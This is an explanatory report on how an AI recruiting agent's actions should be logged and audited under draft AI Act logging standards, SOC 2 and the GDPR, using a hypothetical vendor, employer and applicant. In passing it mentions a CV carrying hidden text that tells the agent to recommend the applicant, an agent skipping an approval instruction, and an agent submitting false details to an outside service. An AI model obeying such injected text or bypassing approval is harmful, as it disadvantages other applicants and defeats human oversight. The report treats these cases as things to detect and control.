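| Time | When the event occurred | 2028-02-14T10:32:07+01:00 |
| Source | Which component, system, user or observer generated the entry | V's email tool |
| Event code | The type of event | Message sent |
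| Content | The data recorded | Recipient A-1042; rejection template 3 |
| Severity | How important the event is | Routine |

The draft presents these as typical components, so an entry without a severity level could still conform. It recommends that entries have timestamps ("should") and requires that a timestamp be accurate enough for the type of event ("shall"). If the clock on V's server runs a minute behind the one on E's database, the log could show the agent sending the email before the recruiter approved it.

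An entry can have all five parts and still not show whether anyone approved the email. Under a separate requirement, logging functions must make it possible to trace connections between events and entries if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. All three conditions seem to hold for linking an approval to the email that follows it. V could meet the requirement by adding the approval's identifier to the content of the email entry.

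### Triggers and required information

ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, users' requests and their outcomes, and the transmission of user information.
- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift, which is a gradual change in how well a model performs.
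- **Human oversight:** interventions by users or operators, according to VDE.

Clause 8 has separate headings for required and recommended information, but only the headings are free to read. VDE's summary of the clause focuses on errors. It lists error codes, messages, severity and context, the failed operation, retries, fallback measures, notices to users, escalation and recovery. It also lists timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. VDE does not distinguish required items from recommended ones, so readers cannot tell from the summary whether a user ID is mandatory.

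This emphasis suits a system that fails visibly. A recruiting agent can cause harm even when every component works and no error code appears, for instance by consistently undervaluing foreign degrees. To detect that, V would have to rely more on the triggers for bias and for request outcomes.

### Risk as the test, and the duty to explain it

ISO/IEC's draft requires V to consider risk when deciding which events to detect, which of those are relevant and which relevant events to log. The technical documentation must explain and justify the criteria, as far as this applies to the system. Under Article 12, it is only prudent for V to explain why it logs some events and leaves out others, but the standard would require it to do so.

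The documentation must also cover privacy and resource constraints, timestamp accuracy, interfaces with other systems, and what happens if logging fails. If the log storage is full, for example, V's agent can either keep sending rejections without a record or stop. Stopping before any step that affects an applicant seems safer, even if it delays the recruiter.

Another item requires V to specify interactions with "human controllers". The term here means people authorised to monitor the system's output and correct it, such as E's recruiter, whereas under the GDPR the controller is E itself. An engineer and a privacy lawyer could therefore interpret a field called "controller" differently, so V would be wise to choose another name.

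### Which events V would log

The table applies both drafts to one run of the recruiting agent. The choices in it are inferences from the risk test, and another provider could justify different ones.

| Event | Log it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter tells the agent to screen applicants for R-77 | Yes | A user request, which also shows the purpose of the run |
| Agent opens A-1042's CV | Yes, with a reference to the file | Shows which data contributed to the proposal |
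| CV is a scan that the software can barely read | Yes | An unusual input that could hide a qualification |
| CV contains hidden text telling the agent to recommend the applicant | Yes | A potential attack that could disadvantage other applicants |
| Agent proposes rejection | Yes | The outcome most likely to cause harm |
| Recruiter approves or overrides the proposal | Yes | Human oversight |
| Recruiter misses the deadline to respond | Yes | An expected change that did not occur |
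| Rejection rate for one group rises sharply | Yes | Possible unwanted bias |
| Agent reformats a date for display | No | No plausible effect on an applicant |
| Server's processor load changes | Usually no | Relevant only if it disrupts screening |

CEN's definition of an event does little to determine what V should log. CEN gives processor load as an example, but V can recognise a change as an event and still have good reason not to log it.

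It is less clear which retries V should log. Under the risk test, V could leave out retries that affect no applicant, but it should log a repeated attempt to email A-1042, because she might receive two rejections or none. However, VDE's summary includes retries in the information to log about errors, which might suggest that V should record every one.

V might also leave out most of the text the model generates before reaching a proposal. This text is bulky and may repeat sensitive details from the CV, and ISO/IEC's draft allows a log's contents to be limited for privacy reasons. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. V should therefore review its list after the first few vacancies and whenever M changes the model.

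### How well the drafts fit delegation between agents

If V's second agent, which checks certificates, cannot find A-1042's degree, the first agent may propose rejecting her. An investigator would want to know what the first agent asked for, what the second was allowed to do, what it reported and how that report affected the proposal.

ISO/IEC's draft covers part of this. It lists interacting AI systems as a source of log data, with "decision handoffs" and coordination between models as examples. It also lists communication between a system and its components, which would include the second agent if V built it into the product. A-1042 could lose the job over a wrong certificate check, so the risk test and the requirement to connect related events are strong reasons to log the request and the result.

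The drafts are much less specific about authority. The source field identifies what generated an entry, so it could name the second agent, but it does not show whom that agent was acting for. None of the five parts records the principal, the permissions passed on or the task that led to the delegation. The trigger headings do not mention delegation or tool calls, and the example events in CEN's draft concern matters such as sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality. The paid clauses may contain more, although their headings do not indicate it.

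Neither draft prescribes a fixed format, so V can put the missing details in the content field. But another supplier may omit them or name them differently. If V bought its certificate-checking agent from that supplier, E might be unable to trace the check back to the recruiter's instruction, even if both products followed the drafts.

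## What SOC 2 auditors need from agent records

A SOC 2 examination covers the promises vendor V makes to its customers, whereas the AI Act and the draft logging standards mainly address harm to people such as A-1042. Suppose V promises employer E in their contract that the agent won't change an applicant's status until a recruiter approves the change. V's auditor has to judge whether V's controls gave reasonable assurance that V kept this promise, and much of the evidence will come from the agent's records.

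### The system description and the two types of report

The auditor's opinion covers both management's description of the system and the controls. A comparison of SOC reports on the U.S. Department of Labor's website (2022) lists the AICPA's Description Criteria for the description and its Trust Services Criteria for the controls. If V called its product "recruiting software" without mentioning that an agent changes records and sends emails, the description could be misleading even if every control worked.

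A Type 1 report covers only the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, usually three to twelve months.

Type 1 and Type 2 reports need different evidence. For a Type 1 report dated 31 March 2028, the auditor could read the configuration of V's approval step and watch the software hold one rejection until a recruiter approved it. A Type 2 report for January to March needs evidence from the whole quarter. If V switched on logging in March, it would have no records for January and February and could not create them afterwards.

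The examination may also cover only part of a company. According to the AICPA, the Trust Services Criteria can apply to a whole entity, a subsidiary or a division. E should therefore check that V's report covers the recruiting agent and not just another product, such as payroll.

### Why SOC 2 has no list of log fields

The SOC 2 criteria describe outcomes, and the company chooses controls to achieve them, so SOC 2 does not prescribe a log format or a set of fields for agent records. Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 revision changed neither the criteria nor this approach.

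Each criterion comes with "points of focus", which the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) describes as considerations that could apply to a company's controls, not as criteria. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* adds that a company does not need a control for every point. The company and its auditor must decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

The control therefore determines which fields the records need. If V's control is that a recruiter approves every rejection, its records must identify the recruiter and the approval. If V instead promised to find and reverse wrong rejections within a day, it would need to record the times of the rejection, the discovery and the reversal.

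The table gives one plausible control for each of the main security criteria. The first column paraphrases the criterion, and the other columns are inferences for V's agent. "CC" stands for common criteria, which apply regardless of the categories a company includes in its examination.

| Criterion | Possible control | Auditor's test | Fields the test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC6.1: protect information through access security | Software refuses tool calls outside the assigned vacancy | Attempt a forbidden call; inspect refusals from the period | Agent, vacancy, file requested, result |
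| CC6.2: authorise users before issuing credentials and remove credentials that are no longer authorised | A manager approves each agent credential, and V revokes it when the customer leaves | Compare active credentials with approvals and contract end dates | Credential identifier, owner, approver, issue and revocation times |
| CC6.3: limit access by role, considering least privilege and segregation of duties | The agent can propose a rejection but cannot approve it | Select status changes and inspect the approval of each | Change and approval identifiers, approver, both times |
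| CC7.2: monitor for anomalies and analyse them | An alert goes to an analyst if the agent opens files from another vacancy | Select alerts and inspect the analyst's work | Alert rule, related events, analyst, review time, conclusion |
| CC7.3: evaluate security events | A manager decides whether each confirmed event is an incident | Select events and inspect the decisions | Event identifier, decision, reasons, manager |
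| CC7.4: respond to incidents | V halts the agent, revokes its credentials and tells affected customers | Follow an incident from detection to closure | Times of each step, affected applicants and customers |
| CC8.1: authorise, test and approve changes | A second person tests and approves every change to the agent | Select changes and inspect tests and approvals | Old and new versions, author, tester, approver, release time |

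The points of focus for CC6.1 already refer to identifying software and managing its credentials. V therefore has little reason to wait for agent-specific guidance before including its agent in its access controls, even though CC6.2 refers to "users", which might suggest that it covers only people.

### Testing 25 database changes

Suppose V's auditor wants to test the approval step for the first quarter of 2028. V exports a list of all 18,240 changes its agent made to customers' applicant databases in that period. This list is the population, the full set of items from which the auditor draws a sample.

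The auditor selects 25 changes at random and asks V for the authorisation of each. One of them is the rejection of A-1042 on 14 February. V's records contain these details:

| Field | Database change | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CH-88213 | AP-60417 |
| Applicant | A-1042 | A-1042 |
| Action | Status changed from "under review" to "rejected" | Rejection approved |
| Time | 10:32:05 | 10:31:48 |
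| Person or program | V's recruiting agent | Recruiter at E |
| Related entry | AP-60417 | CH-88213 |

The auditor checks that the approval came before the change and that both entries concern the same applicant and the same action. An approval to invite A-1042 to an interview would not authorise her rejection. The auditor also checks that the person who clicked "approve" had the recruiter role in V's software at that time, since a current user list might include someone who received the role later, in April.

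V's software can enforce the recruiter role, but E decides who gets it. V's report would probably list assigning the role as a complementary user entity control, meaning one that V expects its customers to operate. If E gave the role to every employee, V's approval step could pass the test and still offer E little protection.

The sample size of 25 is illustrative, and the auditor has to decide how many items give enough evidence. If a share *p* of all changes lacks approval, the probability that 25 randomly selected changes all have approval is approximately (1 − *p*)²⁵. With a failure rate of 10%, the auditor would have about a 7% chance of seeing no failures. At 5%, the chance would be 28%, and at 1%, which here means about 182 unapproved changes, it would be 78%. A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence against widespread failure but weak evidence against occasional failure.

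If one of the 25 changes has no approval, the auditor records a deviation, meaning that the control did not work as described, and looks for the cause. For example, a faulty release might have disabled the approval step for two hours on 9 February, which would cast doubt on every change made during that time. The auditor might test more changes or look for another control that would have caught the problem. One deviation does not necessarily lead to a qualified opinion, but it appears with the other test results in the Type 2 report, where E can read it.

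Structured records allow a stronger test. V or its auditor could query all 18,240 changes and list any without a matching approval. The auditor would still want to inspect some entries by hand, for example to check whether the approval screen showed the right applicant.

Auditors often test an automated control fewer times than a manual one, because ordinary software handles the same situation in the same way until someone changes it. That reasoning applies when code blocks every change that lacks an approval identifier, but not when the only safeguard is an instruction telling the agent to ask for approval first, because a model may follow an instruction in one run and ignore it in the next.

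### Why the population must be complete and accurate

The auditor can only select changes that appear in V's export, so a sample of any size will miss changes the export omits. Suppose all the agent's calls pass through a gateway, which counted 18,368 database changes for the quarter. The export has only 18,240, so 128 are missing. The logging service may have failed for a few minutes, or a fault may have let those changes bypass both the approval step and the log.

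The test is also meaningless if V produces the list by searching its approval records and exporting the related changes, because every change on the list will then have an approval. V has to build the list from the changes themselves.

An auditor can check the population in several ways:

- read the query that produced the export, including its filters and time zone
- compare the total with a count from a separate system, such as the gateway
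- take changes from a customer's database and look for them in the export, to test completeness
- take changes from the export and look for them in the database, to test accuracy

The export also needs to be accurate. If it included 3,000 changes from V's test environment, the auditor might spend part of the sample on applicants who don't exist. V could avoid this by recording the environment in every entry.

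Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that draft revisions to the AICPA's attestation standards would strengthen the provisions on evidence and risk assessment. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board had not issued a final version by 22 August 2026.

### What happens with a shared service account

Suppose V's agent and V's support engineers share the database account "svc-recruit". The database log shows that this account rejected A-1042 at 10:32:05, but not whether the agent or an engineer made the change.

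If V can find agent-made changes only by searching for the account "svc-recruit", the results will also include the engineers' work, so V cannot give the auditor an accurate list from which to draw the sample.

V may still pass the test if its own software recorded each tool call and added the same identifier to the database entry. The auditor could then link the change to a run and an approval. Without that link, the auditor might report deviations or conclude that the evidence is insufficient to support the control.

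The shared account also weakens the access controls. V cannot revoke an engineer's access without changing the agent's password, and it cannot show that the agent has only the permissions it needs. Separate identities for the agent and each engineer would solve most of these problems, although V would also have to record who the agent was acting for.

### Why an unread log does not meet a monitoring control

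CC7.2 requires a company to monitor its systems for anomalies and analyse those it finds. A complete log supports this work, but a person or a tool still has to examine it.

Suppose V's control is that an analyst reviews the agent's refused tool calls every week. V has complete logs for all 13 weeks of the quarter but review notes for only nine. The other four weeks are deviations, even if the agent did nothing wrong, because V can't show that the reviews took place.

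The auditor will want the review record to show who reviewed the calls and when, what period and alerts the review covered, what the analyst concluded and what happened next. If an analyst closed 400 alerts in two minutes with the comment "OK", the timestamps would suggest that nobody analysed them. V could use software for the first review, but it would then need records showing that the alert rules were running and that a person handled the alerts.

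Timing also matters. Suppose V's agent could submit forms on outside websites, and in February it sent a certificate-checking service false details about A-1042. If nobody noticed until April, the log might still show exactly what happened, but E could already have filled the vacancy. A monitoring control for such an agent would need a rule that flags unexpected submissions and a person who responds in time.

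CC7.3 and CC7.4 cover what a company does after an alert. If the agent sent rejection emails to the wrong people, V would have to decide whether this was a security incident, stop the agent and find everyone affected. The auditor would compare the time of the first alert with the times when V made that decision, stopped the agent and notified customers. If V had no incidents during the period, the auditor could not test whether the response procedure worked in practice, and would normally state this in the report. Results from a practice exercise could show only that V had rehearsed the procedure.

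### Changes to prompts, models and tool permissions

CC8.1 covers changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. It does not mention prompts or AI models, but it is reasonable to treat them as part of the system, because a new sentence in an agent's instructions can change its behaviour as much as new code can.

Suppose an engineer at V adds the instruction "treat employment gaps of more than a year as a weakness". The agent may then propose rejecting more applicants, particularly those who took time off to care for children. If engineers edit prompts on an administration page, this change may not appear in V's code release log. An auditor who samples only code releases would then miss the change that had the greatest effect on applicants.

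Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the revised points of focus emphasise segregation of duties in change management. For V, this would mean that the engineer who wrote the instruction could not also approve it. If V used an AI agent to write prompts, a person or a separate process would need to approve them.

V would need slightly different evidence for each kind of change:

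- **Prompt:** the old and new text, the reason for the change, and the results of running both versions on the same set of past or invented applications.
- **Model:** the old and new model identifiers, M's notice if there was one, and test results. If M can replace the model without notice, V should request a fixed version where M offers one.
- **Tool permission:** the tool, the actions it allows and who approved it. Permission to delete applicants would also be an access decision under CC6.3.

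Some actions alter the agent's output without changing V's system. When E's recruiter enters the criteria for R-77, she is using the service as V designed it. V's system description should make this distinction clear, because an auditor might otherwise expect V to test and approve every customer's criteria. Updating A-1042's status is also ordinary use, even though CC8.1 includes the word "data".

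The auditor can use the agent's own records to help test whether the list of changes is complete. If the record of each run includes the versions of the prompt, model and tool settings, the auditor can extract every version used during the quarter and ask for evidence that each was approved. For example, if the runs used prompt versions 41, 42 and 43 but V has approvals only for 41 and 43, V has to explain how version 42 reached its customers.

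### Relying on model company M

If V relies on M's controls, for example to keep applicants' data confidential during a model call, M is a subservice organisation. V's management then has to include those controls in its report or carve them out.

If V includes M's controls, the auditor also tests them, which requires M's cooperation and a written assertion from M's management. A large model company has little reason to provide these separately for every customer, so V will probably carve M's controls out. V then lists the kinds of controls it assumes M has, such as limits on which M employees can read customers' data.

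V still has to manage the risk of relying on M. Under CC9.2, which covers vendors and business partners, a plausible control is for V to review M's SOC 2 report every year. V's auditor could ask who read the report, what exceptions it contained and what V did about them. Keeping a copy of the report would not be enough, just as keeping an unread log isn't enough for monitoring.

The reviewer should also check whether M's report covers the model service V uses and the period of V's examination. If the period covered by M's report ends on 30 September 2027, the report contains no test results for V's examination period of January to March 2028. M's management might supply a "bridge letter" stating that nothing material has changed since September, but this would be M's own statement, not an auditor's finding.

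For each model call, V should keep the time, M's request identifier and the model version so that it can ask M about that call. These records do not show what M's staff did with the data, so V depends on M's report and contract for that information.

### Processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy

V can add these three categories to its examination if they matter to its promises.

Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation. V could check this in part by reconciling the applications in each run with their outcomes. For R-77, 120 applications might produce 118 proposals and two errors that the software passes to the recruiter. The auditor would select several runs and repeat the check, using the run identifier, applicant identifier, outcome and any error. If the numbers don't match, the system may have dropped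 an application without a decision.

These tests depend on what V promised. If V states in its specification that the agent applies the customer's criteria, the auditor can examine whether V's controls over how the agent applies them worked. The auditor's opinion would not cover whether E's criteria were fair or whether A-1042 was the best applicant.

The confidentiality criteria, C1.1 and C1.2, cover protecting and disposing of information that a company has agreed to keep confidential. V's control might be to remove E's salary limits from model calls and delete them from V's systems when the contract ends. The auditor could search a sample of model calls for salary figures and compare deletion times with contract end dates. To support these checks, V needs to record the type of data, the recipient of each call and the time of deletion. The logs need the same controls, since a log that copies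 every prompt may become V's largest store of confidential information.

The privacy category contains the clearest exception to the rule that companies choose their own records. P6.2 requires a complete, accurate and timely record of authorised disclosures of personal information, and P6.3 requires the same for unauthorised disclosures that the company detects or learns about. Suppose V's agent sends A-1042's degree certificate to an outside checking service. V's control could block the transfer unless the service is on an approved list. The auditor would select transfers from the gateway's records and check that each appears in the disclosure record. The criteria do not list the fields this record must contain, but to be useful it would need to include the person concerned, the type of data, the recipient, the time and the authority for the transfer.

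### AICPA guidance on AI agents

As of early December 2026, the AICPA does not appear to have issued final guidance on how to test an AI agent's records in a SOC 2 examination. The criteria in force predate today's agents. The audit firm Schellman writes in an undated article that the AICPA has no concrete requirements for companies that use AI. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, describes a practice aid from October 2026 as guidance for audits of financial statements, so it does not appear to cover SOC 2 examinations.

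Auditors and vendors are meanwhile applying the existing criteria. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* advises considering whether AI is relevant to the system, the service commitments and the system requirements. V's agent is clearly relevant because V sells it, but an internal chatbot that V's staff use to book holidays probably isn't. KPMG also advises considering the audit team's competence, which is sensible because an auditor who doesn't know that prompts can change separately from code won't ask for a list of prompt changes. McGladrey (2026), in *How AI Agents Impact SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, argues that companies must show that their security controls and oversight extend to autonomous technologies. McGladrey wrote this for Teleport, which sells access software for agents, but the same conclusion follows from the criteria.

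In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of more specific SOC 2 criteria. According to Umesh's *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (2026), the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and automated decision-making, among other subjects. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, about four weeks after V's high-risk duties under the AI Act begin, and companies could adopt them earlier. O'Bannon's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA is also consulting on new criteria for the system description. V should design its records with both drafts in mind, but new points of focus would still be considerations, not mandatory log fields.

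Customers can also ask for a separate agent assessment, which an ordinary SOC 2 report does not include. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company have launched a joint review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 covers risks outside existing certifications, such as unauthorised agent actions, but that a new certificate must earn credibility through scrutiny.

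The quality of SOC 2 work varies. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) has linked the arrival of technology vendors in the market to promises of "fast and easy" reports. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the same journal, describes plans for AICPA staff to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the reviewers early. E can do a simpler check by reading the tests in V's report. If the auditor's only test of the agent's approval step was to read V's policy, the report contains no evidence that anyone approved the rejection of A-1042 or any other applicant.

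## What GDPR accountability requires of agent records

While a SOC 2 examination concerns vendor V, the GDPR places the burden of proof mainly on employer E, the controller of the applicants' data. If applicant A-1042 complains that E handled her application unlawfully, E must show that it complied, even though V's software did most of the processing.

The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with the principles for processing personal data in Article 5(1). Article 24 extends this duty to the whole regulation and requires technical and organisational measures that suit the nature of the processing and the risks to people.

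### What accountability implies for logs

Neither article mentions logs. A controller can also demonstrate compliance with policies, contracts, risk assessments and test results, and the best evidence depends on what the controller has to prove. The right-hand column of the table below is inference.

| Principle in Article 5(1) | What E can show with documents | What E probably needs action records to show |
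|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness, transparency | Legal basis for recruitment; privacy notice | That the agent treated A-1042 as the notice describes |
| Purpose limitation | Written purposes; limits on the agent's tools | That the agent used her file only for R-77 |
| Data minimisation | List of data the agent needs | Which files the agent opened |
| Accuracy | Procedure for correcting data | Which version of her CV the agent read |
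| Storage limitation | Deletion schedule | That the deletion took place |
| Integrity and confidentiality | Security policy; access rights | Who opened or changed her file |

Documents are weaker evidence for an agent than for ordinary software. If a program always opens one file per application, E can largely prove this from the code and a test. An agent chooses its steps, so its design documents show only what it could do. The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) writes in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that without strict control over an agent's sources, versions and memory, the same input can lead to different actions on different days.

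### The register and records of single actions

E's Article 30 register lists recruitment only as an activity, but E would still have to check that entry before using V's agent. According to the AEPD, replacing traditional means with an agent may change the data categories, recipients, transfers abroad, retention periods or security measures in the register.

An accurate register cannot show what happened on 14 February 2028, when the agent rejected A-1042. It might correctly list V and company M as recipients even though the agent sent her CV to a third company that day.

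The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made the distinction less clear in *Pankki S* (2023), which concerns a Finnish bank's logs of staff who looked up a customer's data. In one paragraph, the court treats those logs as corresponding to "records of activities" under Article 30. Read literally, this could mean that everyone who must keep a register must also log every look-up.

That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 30(1), which requires categories and general descriptions. The court also had to decide only what the customer could see, and not what the bank had to record. It is safer to conclude only that if E has such logs, they are part of its evidence of compliance and the data protection authority can demand them.

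### When action records become necessary

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. Its examples include encryption and regular testing, but not logging. A small firm with a locked filing cabinet might reasonably manage without an access log. But E's agent can open 120 CVs and send emails without further instruction, and E probably couldn't detect misuse without a record of what the agent opened and sent.

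Article 33(5) requires a controller to document the facts, effects and remedial action for every personal data breach, including breaches too minor to report. Suppose a fault in V's email tool attaches the wrong assessments to some of the 96 rejection emails for R-77, and A-1042 receives someone else's assessment.

If V's software recorded the recipient and attachment of each email, E might establish that the fault affected 14 of them. Otherwise E would have to treat all 96 as suspect. E would also have little time to investigate, because it must report a breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. V must tell E about the breach without undue delay. Article 33(5) does not require a log in advance, but E cannot document the facts of a breach if nobody recorded them.

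IAPP reports that the 2026–27 work programme of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities cooperate, includes a planned template for breach notifications. The template could help E and V decide which facts to record.

Article 28 gives V its own reason to keep action records. A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and must give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance with that article. The contract and the recruiter's request may be enough to document the instructions, but they do not show whether the agent followed them.

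For example, an instruction to screen applicants for R-77 against four criteria clearly covers opening their CVs. It probably does not cover searching for A-1042 on social media, so if the agent did that, V may have gone beyond E's instructions. A processor that breaches the GDPR by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. V therefore needs a record that links each tool call to the instruction behind it.

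### Fields that follow from the GDPR

Suppose the agent asks a Swiss university to confirm A-1042's degree. The table shows what E might later need to know about this tool call.

| Field | Basis in the GDPR | Value for this call |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Articles 5(1)(b), 15(1)(a) and 30(1)(b) | Selecting candidates for R-77 |
| Categories of people and data | Articles 15(1)(b) and 30(1)(c) | Applicant; education |
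| Source | Article 15(1)(g) | University's degree records |
| Recipient | Articles 15(1)(c) and 30(1)(d) | The university |
| Transfer abroad | Articles 15(2) and 30(1)(e), and the rules on transfers | Switzerland |
| Legal basis reference | Articles 5(1)(a), 6 and 13(1)(c) | E's assessment LB-03 |
| Processor and instruction | Article 28 | V; instruction I-552 |

The GDPR requires E to know or disclose most of these facts, but it does not require every action record to contain them. The purpose, categories and legal basis are usually the same throughout a vacancy, so V can store them once and add a reference, such as "register entry 7, version 3", to each record. The reference includes the version because E may later change the entry.

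The source, recipient and country may differ from one tool call to the next, so they belong in the record of each call. The record must also name the recipient because, according to the CJEU, a person who asks is entitled to know the specific recipients of her data. A category such as "educational institutions" would be too vague.

Recording a reference to the legal basis is good practice. Neither Article 15 nor Article 30 lists the legal basis, but E must state it in its privacy notice and be able to prove it. E should decide the legal basis beforehand rather than let an agent choose it at each step, and the record should only refer to that decision.

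V also needs to know the GDPR role of each service the agent contacts. Following the AEPD's examples, a service that supplies public opening hours and cannot link the request to a person has no role. The university is probably a separate controller, since it decides for itself how to use its degree records. V can keep these roles in its list of approved tools instead of repeating them in the log.

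### When a proposal counts as an automated decision

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) held that this is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on explicit consent.

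A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

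The judgment also cites a GDPR recital that gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of an automated decision. If V's agent rejected A-1042 without any human involvement, Article 22 would almost certainly apply.

E's recruiter approves each rejection, so it is less certain that Article 22 applies. If she approves every proposal without reading it, her approval is a formality, and E's decision is probably based solely on automated processing. If she reads the application but relies heavily on the proposal, the words "draws strongly" suggest that Article 22 could still apply.

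A reasonable argument against extending *SCHUFA* this far is that the CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection, where the lender could not explain the score and the agency denied having made a decision. Here, E is the controller for both the proposal and the rejection, so A-1042 can direct her questions to E. The judgment does not settle which view applies to a single controller.

E should therefore keep the agent's proposal and the final outcome in separate fields. If the recruiter changed only one of 118 proposals, E would have to consider whether her review had any influence. The agent may have been right about the other 117, so E would also need evidence of what the recruiter did before she approved each one.

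If Article 22 applies, E should record which exception it relies on. The contract exception is doubtful for R-77, since a recruiter could read 120 applications herself. Consent is also weak, since applicants may fear they won't get the job if they refuse. Under either exception, E must at least let A-1042 obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Records of her request, the reviewer and the result would show whether E did this.

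### Explaining the rejection to A-1042

Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

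The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, because they are not concise and intelligible.

E therefore cannot answer A-1042 by sending her the agent's full audit trail. Someone has to turn the trail into an explanation, which is possible only if it contains the right material:

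- the personal data the agent used, with the version of each document
- the criteria and instructions in force at the time
- the agent's finding on each criterion
- the versions and settings of the model and software
- the proposal and the final outcome

Suppose R-77 required 36 months of payroll experience, and the agent found only 26 months in A-1042's CV. E could tell her that she met three of the four criteria the agent checked, and that the missing ten months led to the proposal. A-1042 might then point out a 14-month payroll job on page two that the agent had missed. That would bring her total to 40 months and give her a concrete reason to contest the rejection.

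E could add that the agent would have proposed an interview if it had counted at least 36 months. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept this kind of explanation, which tells people to what extent different data would have changed the result.

Such a statement is easy to prove if ordinary code compares 26 with 36, but much harder if a model assesses the CV as a whole. The model may generate a plausible reason that had little to do with its output, whereas the ruling requires the principles "actually applied". V could test the stated reason by running the same CV through the agent 20 times with the missing job added and counting how often the proposal changed.

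To run that test, V needs the original inputs, instructions and model version. The AEPD recommends recording the configuration of a decision, including the inputs, the data exchanged between steps and the settings that control randomness. Even then, the test is impossible if M has withdrawn the model. V should therefore record the finding on each criterion when it is made.

V might object that its instructions to the model are a trade secret. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally excluded access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, E would have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much A-1042 could see. E's contract with V should therefore allow this disclosure.

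If the recruiter's review was real, Article 22 may not apply, and A-1042 may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). She could still obtain a copy of her personal data, including the agent's assessment of her. She might also have a right under Article 86 of the AI Act to an explanation that requires much the same material.

### The log as personal data

A log that identifies a person only as "A-1042" still contains personal data, because E can look up her name. It also contains the recruiter's personal data, such as her user ID and approval times. Keeping the log is therefore processing in its own right and needs a purpose and a legal basis.

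The AEPD considers that legitimate interest can cover an agent system's cybersecurity processing if that processing is necessary and proportionate. Once the AI Act's duties apply, E can probably rely on legal obligation as its basis for keeping the logs that Article 26 requires. That basis does not cover everything V's software stores. If V also kept full prompts for debugging, E would need a separate justification for keeping them.

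V's role may change too. V is E's processor when it logs the agent's work for E. If V analyses the same log to meet its own monitoring duty under the AI Act, this is hard to describe as work on E's behalf, and V is probably a controller for that purpose. The two companies should agree on this in their contract, because A-1042 needs to know which of them is responsible.

Both applicants and recruiters are entitled to notice of the logging. The notice should explain why E keeps the log, who receives it, and how long E keeps it or how E decides that period. The AEPD notes that if an agent sends the data of users or data subjects to another company's AI service, the controller must inform both groups.

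Managers could also use the log to monitor staff. If the recruiter approved 30 rejections between 10:15 and 10:32, her manager could calculate her pace, see when she took breaks and compare her with colleagues. The AEPD considers preventing abuse a proper use of traceability, but warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance". Ranking staff by performance would be a new purpose, and E could not assume that the original justification for the log covered it. National employment law may also restrict such ranking or give a works council a say in it.

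E can reduce this risk by pseudonymising the recruiter's name, which means replacing it with a code and keeping the key separately. A manager counting failed emails does not need her name, but an investigator examining a complaint about A-1042 might. E could record who used the key and why.

If E used the same model for recruitment, payroll and sickness records, M's prompt log could also combine information about people from all three activities. The AEPD advises a "no log" policy for such shared components, under which M would store only the origin and type of each request. The content would go into a separate log for each activity, and E could protect each log according to its sensitivity.

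### What A-1042 can see in the log

In *Pankki S* (C-579/21), a bank employee who was also a customer learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data in late 2013. In 2018 he asked who had done so, when and why. The bank explained that it had been checking for a possible conflict of interest but refused to name the employees.

The CJEU held that the data subject was entitled to the dates and purposes of the look-ups, but not to the employees' names, because they had acted on the bank's instructions. An exception applies when someone needs the names to exercise their rights effectively, but the controller must still take the employees' rights into account. The GDPR covered his request even though the look-ups took place before it applied, because he made the request afterwards.

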